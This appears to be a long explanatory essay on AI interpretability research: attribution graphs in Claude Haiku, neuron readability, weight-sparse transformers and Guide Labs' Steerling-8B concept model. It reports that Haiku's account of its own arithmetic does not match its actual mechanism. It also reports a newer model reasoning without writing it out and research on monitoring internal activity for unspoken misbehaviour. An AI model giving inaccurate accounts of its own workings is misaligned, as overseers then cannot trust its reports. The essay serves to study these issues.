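The sums are this simple only because the researchers hold part of the model fixed. They record how the attention layers moved information during the real run and treat that as given. They also add an error term equal to any difference between the transcoder's output and that of the real neurons, so the calculation ends in exactly the model's real output.

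The result is an attribution graph, a diagram with a node for each active internal feature and an arrow for each influence. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software removes the nodes and arrows that have little effect on the output. This usually cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth while losing about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The researchers label each remaining feature by reading texts in which it is active and checking which words it makes more probable, and they group similar features by hand. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person usually understands a graph in outline within one or two hours.

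The graph describes only the stand-in, which might reach the same output in a different way from the real model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore test the graph's faithfulness, meaning how well it describes what the real model computed. They suppress a group of internal features in the real model, typically by pushing their activity below zero, and check whether the rest of the model changes as the graph predicts. They labeled and grouped the features before they saw the results of these tests.

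### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have learned from similar sentences to go straight from Dallas to Austin. The answer would be the same either way, so nobody can tell from it which happened.

Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the graph. In the longer one, internal features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These combine with features for naming a capital, and together they make "Austin" more probable. There are also direct arrows from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then intervened in the real model:

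| Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names another state's capital |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model completes the sentence with something that is not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

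For the last test, the researchers ran the model on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which internal features stood for California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model named California's capital. This is the most convincing of the four results, because damage to a network can change its answer for many reasons but is unlikely to make it name the capital of the very state the researchers substituted. They had to intervene more strongly in some other swaps, where the replacement was not a US state.

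Feature attribution could have credited the words "Dallas" and "capital", but not Texas, because Texas isn't in the prompt. The graph therefore adds to the answer to the second question, how the model turns inputs into outputs, and it suggests an answer to the third. If the model finds the state first, it should answer "Sacramento" for any city that it places in California, and anyone with access to the model can test this by changing the city.

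### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds two-digit numbers along parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the sum. Internal features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. A separate path deals only with the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model answers 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

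The network needs a separate step for "6 plus 9" because a unit only adds up its inputs before applying its threshold. Suppose a single unit had to recognise every pair of digits that makes 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its totals for these two pairs have the same sum as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same digits appear in the same positions. If the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the unit would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The network avoids this by first recognising particular pairs of digits and then combining the pairs whose sums end in the same digit.

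Addition is unusually easy to study because Ameisen and colleagues could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each internal feature was active. They still made numerous mistakes when they labelled these features from ordinary texts alone. For instance, they took the feature for "6 plus 9" to stand for any sum ending in 5. Labels for vaguer concepts, which nobody can check against a complete list of cases, are probably less reliable.

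The "6 plus 9" feature is also active outside arithmetic, such as when the model predicts the publication year in an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The label therefore describes something the model reuses across prompts.

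The researchers also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph for that conversation contained the same parallel paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition through different processes. Its explanations imitate those in its training data, in which people described their own methods.

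The intervention tests support the parallel paths, though not in every detail. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. That alone doesn't rule out carrying, which also gives 98 for 39 + 59. Better evidence is that suppressing the path for the last digit left the path for the size of the sum mostly intact, and vice versa, whereas carrying would make the tens digit depend on the last digits. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, but the reasoning that predicts 98 in the first test would predict 92 here.

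If a lender asked a language model why it had refused an applicant, the model could likewise give a sensible account of how a human would have decided, rather than of how it decided itself. Models' written reasoning may also become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey reports that Anthropic's much newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is far better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

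### What the graphs leave out

The Dallas and addition examples are successes that Lindsey and colleagues chose to present. They judged that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is that the transcoder is a rough copy. Ameisen and colleagues replaced a model's neurons with transcoder units and tested how often it still chose the same next token. For a small 18-layer research model, their best version did so in 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard because they used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. They give no such figure for Haiku, but its transcoder was probably less accurate, since its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the small model.

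The error terms in a graph account for what the features miss, but they have no label and no incoming arrows, so a reader cannot trace the steps back past them. In one example, Haiku refused a user's request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph showed that features related to refusal were active, but not what had activated them.

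Graphs can also miss the important step because they take the attention layers as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. According to the graph, the model answered B because an internal feature marked B as the correct option. The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. The researchers found that this problem made their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

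A standard graph also leaves out inactive features, even when they could help explain the model's behavior. Some of Haiku's features represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and features for well-known people and facts suppress them. When Haiku invents an answer, it may be because something wrongly suppressed the "can't answer" features.

Even a graph that looks complete may not match the real model closely. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one internal feature on another in the graph with the effect of switching off the first feature in the real model. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is high enough to make graphs a useful source of hypotheses. But when they made the same change in the stand-in and the real model, the effects were similar one layer later and diverged over further layers.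 They also usually intervened at whichever layers gave the largest effect, which makes the graphs look somewhat better than they are.

For the three questions, the most important limit is that each graph covers one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 internal features they identified that seemed to work across languages, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after pruning. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no internal feature that was active for all twelve. A reader who understands one graph therefore can't assume that the model will reach the same word through the same steps on another prompt.

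The transcoder contains weights that apply to every prompt and could in principle describe the model's general rules, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of them hard to interpret. There are millions of internal features, and almost every pair has some connection, even pairs that are never active together and whose connections therefore never affect an output. The researchers got a readable general picture for addition by keeping only the internal features that were active on sums.

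Outsiders can't repeat the work on Haiku because Anthropic does not publish its parameters. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and the non-profit EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method. Publishing a model's parameters is therefore useful because it lets other people run these tests, even though nobody can read the parameters directly.

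### Several circuits for the same answer

Even when a graph predicts the output, other graphs may predict it too. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same problem. Several popular methods, including feature attribution, tools related to the transcoder and even some intervention tests, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random parameters and so have learned nothing.

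Méloux and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate, state how uncertain it is and test it against specific alternatives. They also ask whether the usual questions about a network are identifiable, meaning that the evidence could in principle single out one answer.

A circuit that reproduces a model's outputs may not be the only one that does. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network flags an applicant when exactly one of two credit agencies reports a late payment. One part of the network counts the reports and checks whether the count is one. Another part checks whether the two agencies disagree. Both parts give the right answer in all four possible cases, and the network flags the applicant if either check is positive. A researcher who isolates either part will find that it reproduces every output. Suppressing that part alone changes nothing,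 because the other still works. A researcher who found only one of these circuits would therefore be wrong to call it the model's method.

Haiku has overlapping circuits of this general kind. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied, such as one directly from Dallas to Austin and one through Texas. The swap to California is good evidence that the model uses the Texas step, but it doesn't rule out other routes.

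The choice of stand-in also affects the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and traced it with two kinds of transcoder. With units that could write to only one layer, the graph had a chain of seven steps, all of them internal features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged this chain into features in the first layer. The two graphs show the same topic and answer but differ in how many steps the model takes. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the longer one suggested that features for Copenhagen and Denmark kept reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the shorter one could not show.

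### Whether single neurons were readable all along

Researchers wouldn't need a stand-in, or its error terms, if they could read the neurons directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that researchers mostly can. In preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. They don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

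Cammarata helped find the early evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now attributes that response to a V shape that cats and cars share. The last layer of the image model had also seemed almost wholly unreadable. When he retrained the model with the same size and data but a better design, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He argues that many of the remaining odd combinations arise because a neuron comes to detect more things step by step. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

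An earlier project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure, but the models, tools and definition of "interpretable" have all changed since then. Cammarata himself warns that the 90% figure depends on how much weak activity to count and what counts as one job.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits directly on neurons and found that neurons gave as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders, an older kind of stand-in. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the two teams compared neurons with different stand-ins and selected the neurons in different ways.

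In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in an open-weight Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes "John" more probable. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so a neuron that researchers can interpret is seldom a complete explanation.

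Readable neurons already have some practical value for detecting harmful text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by the same two researchers, found that neurons do this better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as a classifier trained for the job.

The more serious difficulty is how many neurons a reader would have to consider. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are sparse, meaning only a few matter at a time. Their evidence comes from a Qwen model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. When they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (about 8%), the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

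inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with the same limit on the error. The necessary share of neurons fell as models got larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, reading 286,000 labels at one a second would take more than three days, for a single token. This overstates the work needed to answer one question, since most of those neurons probably have little to do with it. Someone would still have to find the relevant ones and work out how they interact, and labels alone don't help with that.

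According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. It isn't obvious how to measure that share, but Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because a person can know what each part of a machine responds to without knowing what the machine will do. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers originally wanted to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. An audit of labels doesn't test whether they can do so.

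Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose whole models. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring a model's internal activity for misbehaviour it does not put into words, and finding out why a model did something harmful in a particular incident. Someone investigating a single incident can use an explanation that covers only one prompt, as long as tests in the real model support it.

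## Training a language model to be readable

Anthropic's researchers studied a finished model, so they had to build a rough stand-in before they could read its steps. Developers can instead train a model to have readable parts, much as Amsterdam chose a readable type of model for welfare applications. OpenAI researchers tried this by removing almost all the connections inside small language models. The company Guide Labs built a much larger model that expresses its predictions in terms of concepts, many of them named in advance.

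### Removing most of the connections

Neurons in an ordinary language model typically have thousands of connections each. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code while holding most of the models' parameters at zero, which has the same effect as removing connections. In their sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero.

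The aim is to discourage superposition, because spreading a concept over several neurons takes connections, and a sparse model has few to spare.

Training works much as usual, except that after each adjustment the software keeps only the largest parameters in each table, ignoring their sign, and sets the rest to zero. If a table contains 0.9, −0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 and the limit is two, the software keeps 0.9 and −0.7. A parameter at zero can return if a later adjustment makes it large enough to displace another. The model starts with all its connections, and their number falls gradually over the first half of training.

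### Finding the circuit for one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it.

Their software puts an on/off switch on every node, meaning a neuron or a single value that a layer reads or writes. Switching a node off holds it at its average value over the training text. The software adjusts the switches to reduce both task errors and the number of nodes left on. It stops at a fixed level of accuracy, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The switches are the same for every prompt, so the circuit describes how the model does the whole task, whereas each of Anthropic's graphs describes one prompt.

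The researchers switched off the rest of the model to test whether each circuit was sufficient for its task, and the circuit still reached the target accuracy. Then they switched off only the circuit, and the rest of the model did the task much worse, so the circuit was also necessary. The second test rules out another circuit that does the same job just as well.

The checks are still not conclusive. Suppose a node outside the circuit is at 0 in half of all texts and at 10 in the other half. Holding it at its average of 5 might help the circuit by removing a disturbance that is present in the real model. A stricter test would set the node to the values it takes in randomly chosen texts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet this stricter standard, although they argue that using averages is more likely to make a circuit look worse than better.

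### How the model closes a quotation mark

Python programmers can put text in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. After `print('hi`, the model should write `')`, and after `print("hi`, it should write `")`. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both single and double quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

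The second step takes place in a later attention layer. The detector determines which earlier token the layer copies from, and the type neuron supplies what it copies. Here is the calculation for `print('hi` with invented values:

| Token | Quote detector | Share of attention | Quote type | Amount copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| `('` | 4 | 96% | −2 | −1.9 |
| `hi` | 0 | 2% | 0 | 0 |

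Each token's share is e raised to the power of the detector's value, divided by the sum of these powers for all the tokens. For the opening mark, that is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1 + 1), or about 96%. The total copied is −1.9, and a negative total makes the model choose the single mark. If the opening mark were double, the total would be +1.9 and the model would choose the double mark.

A reader can answer all three questions about this task. Only the opening quotation mark matters as input. The model finds that mark and copies its type, so if a text opens with a double mark, the model should close it with one.

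### Predicting the model's mistakes

The circuit for closing lists is a better test of understanding, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict mistakes. Python lists can contain other lists, so a model has to choose between `]` and `]]`. They found that one model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and writes `]]` if the average is high enough.

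Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, so the model closes two lists. One bracket in ten tokens averages 0.1, so it closes one. But two brackets in 20 tokens also average 0.1, so the model should wrongly close only one. Stray opening brackets in a comment before a simple list should make it close two lists when only one is open.

Both mistakes occurred, and the one with long lists also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could tell from the circuit which unfamiliar inputs would produce a wrong answer, which is strong evidence that they understood the circuit.

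The researchers explained only three circuits by hand, and chose them because the circuits looked simple. Each took about a day. The third, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set of items, was less cleanly separated from the rest of the model. Even the bracket circuit would be hard to find without a task in mind. Its main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network, compared with only 41 for the main parts of the quotation circuit. The parts of the bracket circuit that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217.

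### The price of sparse connections

A sparse model had circuits about 16 times smaller, on average across the tasks, than an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. With the total number of parameters fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues could improve both by adding parameters while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed. But they had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Training on more text also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

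Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest at multiplying full blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way, but only about 60 trillion with the circuits better suited to the scattered numbers in sparse models. Gao and colleagues think sparse models will probably never match the most capable ordinary ones.

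Sparse training is harder to justify if neurons in ordinary models are already fairly readable, as work by Arora and colleagues suggests. But it also reduces the number of connections a reader has to follow, which readable neurons alone don't do.

### Whether small models can represent large ones

In a comment on leogao's (2025) forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, such as those for the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions. These presumably involve far more than two neurons. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large even if the method scaled well, and that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

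Their main reply is that sparse and ordinary models may learn similar circuits, so the small sparse ones could show researchers what to look for in the others. Both types make the same mistake with long lists and have trouble predicting largely the same tokens. This supports the idea but doesn't prove that the circuits match, because different mechanisms can fail on the same inputs.

In a more direct test, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that convert the activity in one into activity in the other. They gave the models text that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's value for the quote type to "single", and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change to the value for whether a line of code should end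 in a colon had a weaker effect. These results are promising, but the ordinary model had only four layers. To reduce the computation needed for a large model, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on text about one important behaviour, such as deception.

A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models. The tests covered OpenAI's coding model, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and an ordinary model with 70 million parameters. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a sparse model anywhere near the size of a leading commercial one.

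### A model with a list of concepts

Guide Labs chose a design that is much easier to scale. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced an 8-billion-parameter model and described it as the first that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to understandable concepts and to its training data. Most of the model is an ordinary transformer, the usual type of network for language models, but it fills in blanks within blocks of 64 tokens instead of always writing the next token.

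The last layer of the transformer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, from which the model calculates a score for every token it could write. Steerling has an extra part, the concept module, that first splits the list into three parts. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report from June 2026, these are:

- 33,732 concepts that the company named before training, such as topics and tones of voice
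- 101,196 "discovered" concepts that the model formed during training
- a remainder, which contains everything else

A token's score is the sum of the contributions from the three parts. Each concept contributes its activity multiplied by its effect on that token, so a reader can calculate exactly how much it added. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts at a time.

To teach the model the named concepts, Guide Labs used software to label about 11 billion short passages. The labels show that a concept occurs in a passage, but not where. If the model gives a concept probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens, the probability that it occurs at least once is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training pushes this figure towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't.

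In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts that contributed most to part of the answer include "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets", but also the less helpful "Small Number Representations".

### How much passes through the concepts

On average, 87.6% of the contributions to a token's score come from the concept module and 12.4% from the remainder. The 87.6% includes discovered concepts as well as those named in advance, so the share from concepts named in advance must be lower.

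People can often name the discovered concepts afterwards. Guide Labs did this in *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) by looking at which tokens each concept makes more probable, and found concepts for British spellings and for "you" in six languages. On the company's own measure of coherence, most discovered concepts scored around 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for those named in advance.

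Even a small remainder can decide an answer. In this invented example, a model is choosing between two words:

| Word | Named concepts | Discovered concepts | Remainder | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "approve" | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| "refuse" | 5.0 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 8.7 |

The concepts supply 87% of the score for "approve", but without the remainder, "refuse" would score higher, by 8.5 to 8.0. An explanation listing only the concepts would therefore leave out the reason for the decision.

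*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a version with no separate remainder, so every prediction had to go through concepts. Guide Labs kept the remainder in the final model because removing it harmed performance too much. In a test with a smaller model, accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations was about 36% with the remainder and 31% without it. Guessing would get 25%.

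The three parts, including the remainder, add up to exactly the list that the transformer produced, so a prediction does not have to go through the concepts. Training encourages it to, partly by switching off some of the remainder at random. This seems to have worked fairly well, since Guide Labs reported in February that removing the remainder from the trained model had only a small effect on its results in several tests.

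### What the concept module costs

The concept module contains about 4% of Steerling's parameters, and Guide Labs expects the share to fall below 1% in the largest models. To measure the module's effect on performance, the company trained smaller models with and without it. It found that the module worsened performance by a small amount that stayed the same as computing power increased. The company also used the small models to forecast Steerling's prediction error. The forecast was 2.61, slightly lower than the actual 2.72.

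Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, compared with 48.2% for Meta's Llama 2 7B, 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B, from the non-profit Ai2. Guide Labs describes this as within about 10% of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Steerling's lead over Llama 2 comes from one school maths test, on which it scored 44.4% and Llama 2 scored 13.1%. Without that test, Llama 2 would be slightly ahead.

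These comparisons don't isolate the effect of readability on performance, because the models also differ in their training data and methods. Guide Labs blames some of Steerling's early weaknesses on hiding too many tokens during training and including too little maths and code. A final stage of training partly corrected these weaknesses. A second 8-billion-parameter model, trained in the same way but without the concept module, would give a much better estimate of readability's effect.

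### What a concept's name can leave out

A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objected that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. Steerling's concepts do affect its decisions, because each concept's contribution is part of the score, but their names can still be misleading.

Suppose a concept named "personal finance" has an activity of 0.9 when a text is about a man and 0.8 when it is about a woman. The final step could use this gap to treat the two texts differently. The explanation would correctly show how much "personal finance" contributed, but gender wouldn't appear in it. Guide Labs discusses this problem, known as concept leakage, with the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender.

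Guide Labs' main defence is to replace the model's own activity values with the correct labels during part of the training, since values the model doesn't set can't carry hidden information. In a test with smaller models, a language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept's most strongly associated tokens matched its name. The average was about 3.7 when Guide Labs kept using the correct labels half the time, and about 2.6 when it phased them out. Guide Labs phased them out in Steerling's final stage of training, because a model in use has to rely on its own values, but the average was still 3.77. That score is good evidence that the names broadly fit, but it wouldn't reveal the hidden information about gender, because "personal finance" could have all the right tokens and still be slightly more active for men.

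Changing a concept's activity can test whether its name is right. When Guide Labs first tried to make Steerling write about particular concepts by strengthening them inside the model, about a third of the concepts never became active. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to such changes, and its combined score for expressing the concept and writing well rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Before that training, describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16.

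The concepts also mostly describe what a text is about rather than how the model reasons. A refused applicant who learned that "Risk and Danger" had made the word "refuse" more probable would still not know what in the application had activated that concept. That depends on the transformer that runs before the concept module, and the transformer's parameters are no easier to read than those of an ordinary model. Guide Labs says it doesn't claim to make the whole model understandable.

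The company uses Integrated Gradients to connect the prompt to the concepts, though this attribution method did little better than guessing in most of Bilodeau and colleagues' tests. The method compares each token with a blank, which appeared constantly in Steerling's training. This avoids the problem of unrealistic inputs, but the impossibility theorem applies whether or not the baseline is realistic.

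Guide Labs released Steerling's parameters and the code to run it, so outsiders can look for leakage, for example by checking whether the activity of "personal finance" alone predicts a person's gender. Guide Labs did not release the training code, so it would be much harder for outsiders to find out whether different training would reduce the leakage.
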